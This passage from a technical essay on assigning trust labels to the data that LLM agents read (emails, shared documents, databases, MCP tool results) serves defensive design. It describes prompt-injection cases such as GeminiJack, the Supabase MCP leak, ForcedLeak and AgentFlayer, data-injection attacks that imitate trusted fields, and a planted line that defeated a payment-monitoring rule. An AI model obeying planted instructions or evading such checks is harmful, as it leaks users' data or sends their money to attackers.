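Alice writes many of her calendar entries herself, while others arrive as invitations. A conditional label suits these entries, marking the description as trusted if Alice wrote it and untrusted otherwise.

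Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the person named in Friday's calendar entry the amount given there. The payment can go ahead if the user wrote the entry, but not if a stranger sent it as an invitation. A program that checks each tool call as it happens can read the entry and look up its author before deciding whether to allow the payment.

CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs, so it can't do this and marks the description as tainted. It rejects the plan even if Alice wrote the entry. Rewriting the plan helps only if the new version gets the payment details from somewhere else.

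Nikolaou and colleagues leave checks that depend on concrete values to CaMeL, which runs them while the plan is executing. Authorship could be checked the same way. CaMeLoT would approve the plan provisionally, and CaMeL would check the entry's author after reading it. Alice could then use her own entries, but some plans would fail partway through, which checking in advance is meant to prevent.

In PFI, a user can mark her whole calendar as trusted. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the agent can then email her schedule to someone at her request without a warning. But this setting also covers invitations from strangers. PFI can record attributes such as an item's owner, so a rule based on an entry's author would be possible.

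Even a reliable author field can mislead if the assistant creates entries. Costa and colleagues discuss a task in which the assistant looks for a meeting request in Alice's email and adds the meeting to her calendar. The details come from the email's sender, but the calendar may record Alice as the author because the assistant used her account. When the assistant reads the entry later, the conditional rule would label the sender's text as trusted. FIDES's formal model avoids this by giving stored data the combined label of the call that wrote it and the call's arguments. In practice, the calendar or the assistant would have to keep that label with the entry.

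### The labels used to test FIDES and PFI

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added them to test FIDES. They considered trusting authenticated sender addresses and some system timestamps, but chose a simpler rule to get a clear baseline. A field is untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses it. Under this rule, all email bodies are untrusted, whoever sent them. Because the labels were designed to match the benchmark's attacks, FIDES's success against those attacks doesn't test the labels.

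In the banking tasks, transaction amounts and dates are trusted, but subject lines are not. Slack channel names are untrusted, and in a sample run the program also hides each message's body, sender and recipient. These labels can interfere with harmless work. In one task, the user had named the channel she wanted, but the model listed all the channels anyway, and their untrusted names needlessly lowered the context label.

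Even a number can be hard to label as trusted or untrusted. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at the amounts and dates but not the subject lines, decided that a large transaction was suspicious, and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because everything the agent had read was labelled trusted. But anyone who pays money into an account chooses the amount, so an outsider could deliberately trigger the password change.

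The tests also used a weaker policy for payments than the basic one. The program checked whether the decision to send money was trusted but ignored the labels on the payee and amount. It would have allowed a payment to an account number from a stranger's email, as long as the planning model had not read the email itself. AgentDojo's attacks rely on injected instructions, so FIDES's success against them is little evidence of how it would handle false invoices.

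Kim and colleagues wrote PFI's trust policy by hand and tested PFI on attacks that use phishing links or false information instead of instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, these attacks succeeded against a standard agent in 45 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and against PFI in none. However, an attack counted as a failure whenever PFI warned the user, even though a real user might have approved the action. PFI gave an average of 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that warned before every tool call.

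Kim and colleagues also report that PFI gave no false warnings and missed no unsafe uses of data, as measured against labels that they assigned. If they had wrongly labelled a stranger's review as trusted, PFI would have let the agent use it without a warning, and the evaluation would not have counted this as a miss.

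## Colleagues' shared documents and the user's own files

Unlike an email, which arrives once from one sender, a stored document can change many times. The storage system keeps records such as the document's folder, its owner, the accounts that may edit it and the account that last edited it. A program could base the trust label on any of these records, but they often identify different people.

### Five rules for stored items

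1. By place: every item in a folder, drive, repository or database gets the same label.
2. By owner: the item gets the label of the account that owns it, usually the one that created it.
3. By last editor: the item gets the label of the account that most recently changed it.
4. By everyone who could write to it: the item is trusted only if every account with permission to change it is trusted.
5. Field by field: each part of the item, such as the body, the comments or one column of a table, gets its own label according to who can write that part.

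Labelling by location takes the least work, because an administrator decides once and the program never looks up anything about the item. Labelling by owner or last editor takes one lookup per item.

The last-editor rule is the weakest of the five because it ignores everyone who wrote earlier. If a stranger writes a page of payment details and Bob then corrects the spelling, the whole page becomes trusted. This contradicts the combining rule, under which text by several writers is never trusted more than its least trusted writer.

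Labelling a document by everyone who could write to it applies the combining rule to people, and it comes closest to the definition of untrusted content. FIDES can also use the set of possible writers itself as the label. Because permissions can change, the program needs the permissions over the document's whole life or a complete edit history. If Bob lets anyone edit a document on Monday and removes that access on Tuesday, Tuesday's permission list names only Bob, but text that others added on Monday may still be there.

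Field-by-field labelling is the most precise, but it depends on the tool returning the parts separately.

### Bob's document in three states

Suppose Bob keeps a document of suppliers' bank details, which Alice's assistant reads when paying a supplier. Alice trusts Bob for this purpose. The document is in the company's shared drive, which the configuration treats as trusted, and Bob owns it and edited it last. The document could be in any of three states. In the first, only Bob can edit it. In the second, he is still the only editor, but anyone with the link can comment. In the third, nobody else can edit or comment, but Bob has pasted in a web page.

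The table assumes that a comment doesn't count as an edit and that the assistant's tool returns the comments along with the body.

| Rule | Only Bob can edit | Anyone with the link can comment | Bob has pasted in a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| By place | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| By owner | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| By last editor | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| By everyone who could write | Trusted | Untrusted | Trusted |
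| Field by field | Trusted | Body trusted, comments untrusted | Trusted |

The rules disagree only about the document with open comments. Opening the comments doesn't change the folder, the owner or the last editor, so under the first three rules a stranger's comment with a new account number would reach the assistant as trusted text. Labelling the document according to everyone who could write in it prevents this, but also stops the assistant from paying anyone on Bob's list, even if nobody has ever commented. Labelling each field separately lets the assistant trust the list but not the comments. If the tool can't return them separately, a simple remedy is to have it leave out the comments.

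All five rules give the same wrong answer for the document with the pasted page. The web page's author may have written an account number that the assistant will use, but none of the document's records name him. A version history would show that Bob inserted the text, but not where he copied it from. The editing program would have to record the source when Bob pastes the text, as with text that Alice pastes into her own request. It could then label the pasted passage separately or count the page's author among the document's writers. Without such a record, the designer can either bar shared documents from supplying payment details or rely on Bob to have checked what he pasted.

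Another weakness of labelling by place is that outsiders can sometimes add items to the place. SecurityWeek describes GeminiJack, a flaw that the security firm Noma found in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's mail, documents and calendars. An outsider could share a Google Doc about budgets that contained hidden instructions. When an employee later asked the assistant to show the company's budgets, it would also retrieve the outsider's document, even if the employee had never opened it. A rule that trusted everything in the company's search results would have missed this attack, but a rule based on the document's owner would have caught it if the outsider shared the document from his own account.

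### Notes, downloads, code and logs on Alice's computer

Alice's own folder seems easier, because only her account can write to it. If she types a note and saves it there, all five rules correctly label it trusted. But for most other files, the owner and the author are different people.

Suppose Alice downloads a PDF of the plumber's invoice. The file is in her folder, her account owns it, her browser saved it under her account, and no other account can change it. The first four rules label the invoice trusted, even though the plumber wrote every word. Labelling field by field helps only if the program has a record that the file was downloaded. It could then trust the save date, which Alice's computer recorded, but not the text. The PDF's author field doesn't help, because whoever makes a PDF can enter any name.

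When Alice clones a code repository, she copies a software project and its history to her computer. The copy is trusted under the rules based on place and owner. The rules based on the last editor and the possible writers give different answers depending on which copy the program examines. On Alice's disk, her account is the last editor and the only possible writer, but in the original repository a stranger may have made the last change, and many people may have had permission to write. The label should follow the original, because people wrote the text there. The history names an author for every change, so labelling each file by its authors is possible in principle. But contributors normally set that name themselves, so it is weak evidence without a digital signature.

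Alice also runs a small website, and for each visit the server adds a line to a log file with the time, the address requested and the name of the visitor's browser. Anyone on the internet can put words into this file, because visitors choose the address they request and their software supplies the browser name. The first four rules still label the log trusted, because it is in Alice's folder and the server program owns it, makes every change to it and has the only account that can write to it. Field-by-field labelling works well here, with the time trusted because it comes from the server and the other two fields untrusted because they come from the visitor. The log's format must also prevent a visitor's text from being read as a separate entry.

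The rule about everyone who could write to a file fails for the invoice and the log because permission lists show accounts, and many accounts belong to programs that save whatever outsiders send. The rule works if the designer also counts the people who supply a program's input as writers. This is harder to automate because permission lists don't include a website's visitors.

### A company database with a field that customers fill in

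Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, which is right if only staff can add to it. But suppose the database at Alice's employer contains both prices that staff enter and support messages that customers type into a form on the website.

The rules based on where data is stored and who owns it classify the customers' messages as trusted, because the messages are in the company's database. The last-editor rule does too, because the last editor is either the website's software or an employee who changed a message's status. The permission list contains only staff and the company's own software, so a rule based on who can write to the database also classifies the messages as trusted. If the designer counts customers as writers, that rule makes the whole database untrusted, including the prices. Only the field-by-field rule separates the messages from the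 prices.

FIDES can express this distinction. Leaving aside the call's own label, its formal model labels a tool result with the join of the labels of everything the tool may have read. A query that reads only prices therefore returns a trusted result, but the result is untrusted if the query also reads a message.

The second result can keep some of the distinction, because FIDES also allows a separate label on each field of a structured result. A label on a record covers every field inside it unless a field has its own. In Microsoft's prototype for MCP tools, a record with no label of its own takes its label from the fields it contains. A customer's message therefore makes the unlabelled record around it untrusted, but an explicit label on the price can keep it trusted.

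In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack through the MCP server for Supabase, a database service. Willison (2025) quotes the firm's scenario, in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent reads messages that customers submitted, and it has a privileged account that bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. An attacker's ticket could therefore make the agent read private tables. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the agent then wrote the private data into a text field that the attacker could see.

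Labelling by location, owner or database permissions would have missed the attack, because the tickets were in the developer's own database and the attacker needed no database account. The last-editor rule would have caught it only if the program treated the customer, rather than the website's software, as the editor, and only until a staff member updated the ticket. Labelling each field separately would have caught it and left the rest of the database usable.

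Supabase says nobody has reported a customer losing data this way. It had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models. It concedes that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now advises developers never to connect agents directly to live customer data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. This limits what an attacker can steal, but if a developer copies real support messages into a test database, the message field is still untrusted because customers wrote the text.

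Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a similar flaw, called ForcedLeak and also found by Noma. Outsiders could put instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce stored the entries with a company's customer records, where the company's agent could read them. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw by restricting which web addresses the agent can send data to.

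### GitHub's labels for repositories

The GitHub MCP server's optional labels mark files in private repositories as trusted and files in public ones as untrusted, based on who can write to them. In a version from May 2026, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the public documentation for the code that defines the labels, explains that anyone may write content for a public repository by submitting a pull request (a proposed change), whereas only collaborators can get changes into a private one.

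The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because someone with write access normally has to accept a stranger's pull request before it changes the project's files. The rule in effect makes no allowance for that approval, which is a sensible default because a maintainer who checks that code works may not check what its comments would make an agent do. Private repositories also have the same problem as Bob's pasted web page, since many include copies of libraries written by outsiders, which are labeled trusted under the rule.

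A later version of the documentation on pkg.go.dev covers more kinds of content, and the labels depend increasingly on what the content is:

| Content | Trust label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Files in a private repository | Trusted | Only collaborators can add changes |
| Files in a public repository | Untrusted | Outsiders can submit pull requests |
| Issues in any repository | Untrusted | Attackers can control the contents |
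| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted | They repeat arbitrary text, including output from pull requests and downloads |
| Lists of collaborators and teams | Trusted | GitHub maintains the membership data |
| Releases | Trusted | Only collaborators with write access publish them |

The rule for issues is stricter than the one in Microsoft's post, which describes issues from private repositories as trusted. It is safer because an employee can paste a customer's complaint into a private issue, but it will sometimes block an agent working only on text written by colleagues. The rule for job logs classifies Alice's website log correctly for the same reason, since it also allows for outsiders' text in an internal source.

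The rule for releases is more doubtful. A collaborator publishes the release, but GitHub can generate its notes from the titles of accepted pull requests, which outsiders may have written. So it would be better to label the version number separately from the notes.

However, each GitHub result has only one label. According to the documentation, this is because everything in a result enters the agent's context together and could be copied anywhere from there. That argument is mainly about private data, but it applies equally to trust. If the planning model reads a trusted version number next to an untrusted note, the note can influence its next step whatever label the version number has. Separate labels are useful when the program can keep the fields apart, as FIDES does by hiding untrusted fields from the planning model. A company that can't do this gains little from labelling each field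 and should choose tools that return less data.

GitHub (2025) has also added a "Lockdown mode" that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. This rule depends on who wrote the content. An agent that handles bug reports in a public project could still read those from the project's own team, whereas the label for issues would treat the team's reports and a stranger's the same way. However, strangers often report the bugs that the agent is supposed to handle.

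### A tag for uploaded files

When Alice uploads a file to her assistant, the storage records are even less informative about who wrote it than they are for files in her folder, because the upload comes from her account regardless of the author. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose tagging every value the agent extracts from an uploaded file as `from_user_upload`. Policies could then stop tagged values from being used in irreversible actions, such as sending mail outside the company or changing its business records, unless an authorized person grants an exception.

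The proposal is brief, and Tallam and Miller don't report testing it. It still improves on treating an upload as part of the user's own message, because it records how the file arrived without assuming that the user wrote it. It also over-taints some files. If Alice uploads a budget she typed herself and an invoice from a stranger, both get the same tag.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a 2025 demonstration, describes an attack that tagging uploads as untrusted is meant to address. A user who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive uploaded a document from an outsider and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made ChatGPT search her Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and send them to the attacker. Rules based on the owner or last editor would have labelled the document trusted because the user had uploaded it, while the upload tag would have labelled it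 untrusted. To stop the theft, the policy would also have had to cover the display of ChatGPT's reply, because the data left that way rather than through an action such as sending mail.

The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports instead that the attacker only had to share the document with the victim. The attacker would still own a shared Google Doc, so labelling by owner or by everyone with write access would have flagged it, but a tag for uploads would not have applied. An assistant that accepts both uploads and shared documents needs to record how each item arrived.

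Zenity Labs also points out that a malicious employee could plant instructions in every document he can edit. Colleagues might then upload those documents for help with their work. If the company trusts all of its staff equally, none of the five rules would label the altered documents untrusted. The upload tag would still apply to any that colleagues uploaded, because it doesn't depend on the author.

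### Mark of the Web

Windows has attached an origin label to downloaded files since 2004. When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, it usually adds a small record called the Mark of the Web. The record contains a number for the zone the file came from (3 means the internet) and often the web address. Windows stores the record in an alternate data stream, which is attached to the file but separate from its contents, so the contents don't change.

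Other programs read the mark before they open the file. Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted, read-only view, and since 2022 it has blocked macros (small programs inside documents) by default in files from the internet. Windows may also warn the user before running a marked program. Like the basic policy for agents, these measures restrict what can happen next based on the file's origin.

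The mark would have shown that Alice's downloaded invoice came from outside, even though its folder, ownership and permissions suggest that the file is hers. An assistant that reads her files could check for the mark and label the text of any marked file untrusted.

Unfortunately, files often lose their marks:

- When Alice unpacks a downloaded archive, the unpacking program has to copy the mark from the archive to each file inside. Windows' own tool does this, but the popular program 7-Zip had no such option until 2022, and then left it off by default.
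- A disk image is a single file that Windows can open as if it were a drive. For years, the files inside a downloaded image did not inherit its mark, until Microsoft changed this in late 2022.
- The mark depends on NTFS, the usual file system for Windows drives. Many USB sticks use FAT32 or exFAT, which have nowhere to store an alternate data stream, so a file copied to such a stick and back returns without its mark.
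- Alice can remove the mark herself by ticking a box labelled "Unblock" in the file's properties.

Some files never get a mark. A program that fetches data from the internet has to add the mark itself, and Git doesn't normally do this for files in a cloned repository. If Alice copies a paragraph from a marked document into a new one, the new document has no mark. The assistant's own software would have to store the label for files the assistant saves.

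Most of these losses break the combining rule, since an unpacked file should be no more trusted than its archive. The mark is stored separately from the file's contents, so every program that copies or converts the file has to preserve it. If even one program doesn't, a stranger's file will look like Alice's own.

The mark can also appear on harmless text. If Alice writes a report at work and downloads it at home from her online storage, Windows may mark it as coming from the internet, because the mark records the file's last route rather than its author.

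An assistant should therefore treat a mark as a good reason to label a file untrusted, but it should not trust a file just because it has no mark. Many unmarked files have unknown authors. For payments and other consequential actions, the safest default is to treat these files as untrusted too, and to trust only files with a record showing that Alice wrote them, such as notes she typed in an application that tracks what she pastes.

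## Who sets the label, and on what evidence

A browser writes the Mark of the Web, but no single program is responsible for labelling the mail, documents and database records that reach Alice's assistant through tools. The tool's server could label the plumber's email untrusted. So could a gateway between the server and the agent, the framework that runs the agent, an administrator at Alice's employer, or Alice herself. Each of these works from different records and makes different mistakes.

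### Five parties that could label the plumber's email

The tool's server, in this case the program that gives the agent access to Alice's mailbox, has the best records. It can look up which account sent a message, whether the sender's domain authorised the message, and who can edit a document. But it has no record of whom Alice trusts, so it can report that Bob sent a message but not whether Bob may decide where a payment goes. A dishonest server can also send false labels.

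A gateway relays calls and results between the agent and several servers. A company can run one gateway for all its tools, including those whose makers never planned for trust labels. However, gateway rules can use only what the servers return, so they can't use a message's authentication results if the mailbox server leaves them out of its replies. A rule written for one version of a tool may also mislabel the output of the next version.

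The agent framework is the software library that runs the agent loop. It handles every tool's results, so it has to combine the labels, whoever assigned them. Its only evidence about a single result may be the tool's name and whatever the developer declared when adding the tool. If the developer declared nothing, the framework uses a default.

An administrator can say which drives outsiders can write to and which suppliers the company has vetted. But he usually labels a whole drive once, and the label becomes wrong if someone later gives a contractor access. Alice is the only one who knows whom she trusts and for what. She can't see hidden text in a web page, though, and she will tire of answering questions about every source.

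Ideally, the server would supply facts about where content came from, the administrator and the user would decide which principals they trust for which purpose, and the framework would combine the two. But a server that sends labels may decide for itself what is trusted. For example, GitHub's server labels a file in a private repository "trusted", although a user may trust only some of the people who can write to that repository.

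### Labels in MCP's metadata field

MCP messages have a field called `_meta` for information that isn't part of the call or result. In Microsoft's 2026 prototypes, the agent's program uses this field to label each call and its arguments, and the server uses it to label the result.

Each label uses JSONPath, a notation for locating items in structured data, to specify which part of the message it covers. `$` stands for the whole message and `$.arguments.content` for one argument. In Microsoft's example, an agent tries to post an announcement in a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, while the text of the announcement is labelled trusted and readable by only two named people. Clients (the programs that call MCP servers for an agent) can ignore labels they don't recognise, so existing software keeps working, but without any protection.

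A server can also publish a policy for each tool in the `_meta` field of its tool list. The example policy for posting to Teams allows the call if the context is trusted. If the context is untrusted, the policy engine fetches the channel's member list from the server and allows the call if all the members may already read the text. Otherwise, it asks the user. Because the engine fetches the list itself, text that a stranger plants in the agent's context cannot change it.

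All of this is at an early stage. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental mode that maintains the context label and attaches it to every call. Its policies cover only some of the GitHub server's tools, and it doesn't yet support labels with other servers.

### A gateway for servers that send no labels

Microsoft has released the code of a gateway that adds labels for ordinary servers that send none. For every tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a Python function that works out a result's labels from the labels on the arguments, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its Work IQ servers, which include servers for mail and Teams.

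The labelling function is the easiest part to get wrong. Whoever writes it has to know that customers fill in one field of the company database. They can't learn this from the schema, which lists both customers' messages and staff notes as text.

Microsoft also suggests a fallback that needs no labelling functions. It uses annotations, which are short descriptions that MCP servers can attach to their tools. One annotation, `openWorldHint`, indicates whether a tool is open-world, meaning that it deals with outside parties, or limited to a closed domain. The fallback labels all results of open-world tools untrusted, which is correct for web search. It also assumes that anything in a call's arguments may reappear in its result.

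This works less well for the company database, because the annotation describes what a tool connects to, not who wrote the data. A developer could reasonably declare the database tool closed-world, since it reads one internal database. Its results would then presumably get the same label as the query. Because Alice typed the query, the customers' messages in those results would be labeled trusted.

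"Open world" is also ambiguous. In a March post about annotations, the project behind the standard notes that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It recommends treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

### Whether to believe a server's annotations

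Under the MCP specification, all annotations are hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server could declare that a tool only reads files when the tool actually deletes them. When the project was designing annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The project compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the March post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

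If a tool has no annotations, clients should assume that it is open-world and can change and destroy data. Together with Microsoft's fallback, this makes the results of unannotated tools untrusted. This is a good default, but according to the post, clients vary in how strictly they apply it.

Hosmer's rule would discard some useful information. Falsely labeling data as trusted could let a fraudulent payment through, whereas falsely labeling it as untrusted only blocks legitimate work. A client can therefore accept labels that make data less trusted from any server, and accept labels that make it more trusted only from trusted servers. Trusting a server here means believing its labels, not trusting all the data it returns.

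MCP has no standard trust label yet, though several people have proposed one. The March post lists five proposals for new annotations or related features, including "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", a draft from GitHub and OpenAI. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, sets up a group to discuss such proposals and still lists that one as a draft. The group can only make recommendations, and one of its open questions is whether tool responses should have annotations. That question matters for a mailbox because a single annotation on the tool can't distinguish a manager's email from a stranger's.

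Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July, now requires every request to include a `_meta` field. The field must give the protocol version, the client and its capabilities, but it need not include a trust label. Microsoft's labels therefore still work only when both the server and the client recognise them.

### When the developer declares nothing

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES. The framework's documentation describes three ways of labelling tool results, in order of priority. A tool can label each item it returns, so a single mailbox query could return both trusted and untrusted messages. If the items have no labels, the framework uses the trust level that the developer declared for the whole tool. If the developer declared none, the result takes the combined label of the tool's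 inputs.

Taking the output's label from the inputs suits a tool that summarises the text it receives. But under another rule in the documentation, unlabelled tool output is untrusted by default, so that forgetting to label a tool is safe. The two rules can produce different labels. Suppose a developer adds a tool that fetches a supplier's web page and forgets to label it. Alice types the supplier's name, which is trusted input. The page would then be trusted under the first rule and untrusted under the second. Developers can avoid this conflict by declaring a trust level for every tool that fetches data from elsewhere.

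According to the documentation, a content item without a label also counts as trusted. This is reasonable for the developer's own instructions, but it would be a mistake for a stranger's email that lost its label when other code copied the text. The default for undeclared tools protects less against leaks than against injections, because it labels their output public as well as untrusted.

Developers can find over-tainting before it annoys anyone by turning enforcement off and having the framework log the calls it would have blocked. The log won't reveal strangers' text that the framework has wrongly labelled trusted, because that text wouldn't cause a block.

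### Who labels data in published designs

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, up to April 2026. Eight of the papers propose trust labels. In three of them, a developer or administrator assigns the labels during setup. Two others, including FIDES, rely on a security expert, and CaMeL and PFI rely on the end user. In the eighth, software proposes labels and a person checks them.

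These categories are rough. For example, the survey assigns PFI's labels to the end user, although tool developers can set them too.

None of the 21 production systems or 26 plugins surveyed lets users label data. The survey covers only mechanisms in which people take part, so it excludes the labels that Salesforce's platform applies without showing users. It also relies on public documentation, which may omit internal mechanisms.

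Wang and colleagues doubt that effort alone explains why products haven't adopted labels, since even the designs that need the least labelling remain unused. They blame a mismatch between the labels and how people think about their data, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it with users. If they are right, an assistant should ask Alice, for example, whose account numbers she would use for a payment without checking, rather than ask her to choose an integrity label for a folder. Software could then work out the labels from her answer.

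CaMeL and PFI restrict unlabelled items by default, much as the Agent Framework does. Wang and colleagues warn that this default can block legitimate work without the user noticing.

### Content that imitates a trusted field

An attacker may be able to forge the evidence for a label, whoever sets it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which content imitates a field that the tool fills in, such as an email's sender or a comment's author. For example, a stranger could write an email whose body contains text that looks like a separate email from Bob. A parser, the code that splits structured data into fields, would find one email from the stranger, but the model may read it as two emails and treat the second as Bob's.

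In the paper's notation, I is the instructions, D_T the trusted data that the tool fills in, D_U the untrusted content and D_A the attacker's text. The symbol ‖ means that the second item sits inside the first. The attack succeeds if

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)).

On the left, the attacker has put text in the untrusted content. On the right, the same text is part of the trusted data. The ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases. The instructions are the same on both sides, so the agent continues with the user's task but uses false information. A filter that looks for injected instructions won't detect this attack because it contains none.

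Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases involving mail, calendars, files, GitHub, paper reviews and web pages. The models returned the attacker's data in 31 to 43 per cent of attempts when given data in JSON, a common structured format, and in 33 to 100 per cent when given web page elements such as buttons.

Even without an attack, the models answered only 81 to 85 per cent of the JSON questions correctly, although some were as simple as who wrote the first comment. The models date from 2025 and the attackers knew the data format, so these rates may not apply to newer assistants. They are still a good reason to have ordinary code read the author field, since a parser can read it exactly.

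The weakness also affected real products, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In tests, the agents mistook a stranger's GitHub comment for one by a project maintainer and proposed running a command from it. They asked the user for approval first, but their explanations also attributed the comment to the maintainer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. Choi told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any fix.

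In tests with GPT-5.2, defences that kept the success rate of injected instructions to 0.7 per cent or less still let up to 50 per cent of false-data attacks succeed. Adding an unpredictable tag to the real field names makes them harder to imitate. The Hacker News reports that this lowered the attacks' success rate from about 49 to 29 per cent. Many presumably still succeeded because the defence works only if the model takes the tag into account. A defence that tracked the origin of every piece of data stopped all the attacks, but agents using it completed only about a third of their ordinary tasks.

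Trust labels can withstand this kind of forgery if the program takes the sender from the parsed result. The program then treats the imitation email as part of the stranger's message body and labels it untrusted, however the model interprets it. If the program instead relies on the model to identify who wrote a passage, the attacker's text can determine which author the model names.

### A payee rule that one planted line defeated

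Ordinary code can make a similar mistake if it searches text for patterns instead of reading fields. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a payment rule. They checked recorded AgentDojo runs, which list every tool call and its result, against logical rules without running an agent or a model.

They compare two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. Their rule flags any transfer to a payee p for which

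transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p).

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". A payee counts as known if they have already appeared as a recipient or sender in a structured field. A similar rule for AgentDojo's workspace suite flags email to anyone who hasn't appeared earlier in a field such as "sender" or "participants".

Kekatos and colleagues then tested how easily an attacker could make his account look known. They took each attack run that the rules had flagged, added one line naming the attacker's payee or address, and checked whether the flag disappeared. The table gives the results for runs with GPT-4o.

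| | Payee rule (banking) | Recipient rule (workspace) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 203 of 518 (39.2%) |
| Harmless runs flagged | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |
| Flags lost after planting a line, original rule | 379 of 403 (94.0%) | 201 of 203 (99.0%) |
| Flags lost after planting a line, corrected rule | 0 of 403 | 0 of 203 |

The original payee rule is useful when nobody tampers with the evidence. A simpler rule that flagged every financial action caught 79.2 per cent of successful banking attacks but also flagged 44.0 per cent of harmless runs, compared with 24 per cent for the payee rule. The sample had only 25 harmless runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the payee rule's rate is 11.5 to 43.4 per cent. But the improvement is consistent across models. In 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the payee rule removed 75 of the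 simpler rule's flags.

The planted line got past the rule when it looked like a directory entry, or like a quoted or forwarded copy of one. Mentioning the same payee in ordinary prose had no effect. The software identified known payees by searching earlier messages for text in a particular format, so it treated any payee in that format as known. The recipient rule searched only tool results, but this didn't help because the planted line was made to look like a tool result.

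The corrected rule counts a payee as known only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent made. The planted line was not a response to any lookup, so it no longer made the attacker's payee count as known. On these recordings, the corrected rule flagged the same numbers of attacks and harmless runs as the original. The two versions look identical unless an attacker plants evidence, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the flaw.

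Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the correction works only against the attacks they tested. It would fail if an attacker could forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it. Replaying recordings also can't show how a live agent would react when the program blocks a payment, or whether flagging a harmless run would have stopped the user's task.

The result is also hard to apply to Alice because the planted line in the test was not part of the response to any real tool call, whereas a stranger's text usually reaches an assistant inside one. If Alice's assistant searches her mailbox, for example, the real search results can include a fraudster's email. The rule therefore has to specify which lookups count, such as the bank's list of past payments, and the code has to read the payee from the correct field of the response.

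Outsiders can also get themselves into some genuine fields. The payee rule counts people who have sent money as well as people who have received it, so a fraudster could become a known payee by paying Alice a penny. Anyone who emails her could also become a known recipient, because their address appears in the sender field. It would be safer to count only accounts Alice has chosen to pay and addresses she has chosen to write to.

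Kekatos and colleagues propose that a trusted contact should also have existed before the session began. This would exclude a payee planted during the session, but not a fraudster who sent the user a penny the week before. They would also tie each approval to an exact payee and amount, and require explicit confirmation for new payees. They couldn't test any of these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary information. For example, each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user never has a chance to approve a payment.

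### Evidence an attacker cannot write

The most reliable evidence is in records that the agent's program or a trusted server keeps outside the model and that ordinary code reads field by field. An outsider can fill the agent's context with false claims about who wrote what, but this doesn't let them add an entry to the program's log of executed calls. The table compares this log with other evidence a program might use.

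| Evidence | Who writes it | Can a stranger choose what it contains? |
|---|---|---|
| Log of executed calls | The agent's program | No, although he may influence which calls the agent makes |
| List of accounts that can edit a document | The storage service | No, unless someone gives him control over access |
| Result of the DMARC check | Alice's mail provider | No, although his own domain can pass |
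| List of accounts Alice has paid | Her bank | No, unless he tricks her into paying him |
| Annotation on a tool | Whoever runs the server | Only if he runs the server |
| Sender's display name | The sender | Yes |
| Author named in the body of a message | Whoever wrote the body | Yes |
| Model's account of where a value came from | The model | Sometimes, by misleading the model |

Even records that a stranger can't write are useful only if the program gets them directly. If the program reads the model's summary of past payments instead, a stranger's email in the same context could lead the model to change an account number. The program should fetch the list of payments from the bank and compare the account numbers itself, much as Microsoft's policy engine fetches the members of a Teams channel.

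The program can check whether the account number on the plumber's invoice matches one that Alice paid last year, unless this is his first job for her.

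## Results of tools called with untrusted arguments

The program takes the plumber's account number from his email and passes it to the bank's lookup tool to check it. The bank's records are trusted, but the plumber chose the number. Calls like this are common because an assistant often reads something in one place and looks it up in another. The program then has to label the result as trusted or untrusted.

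### The FIDES rule

Suppose the assistant calls a tool f. Let ℓ be the label of the decision to call it, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. Let x₁ to xₖ be the stores that f may read, such as a mailbox, a database or a file, and let τ(x) be the current label of a store x. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues give the result the label

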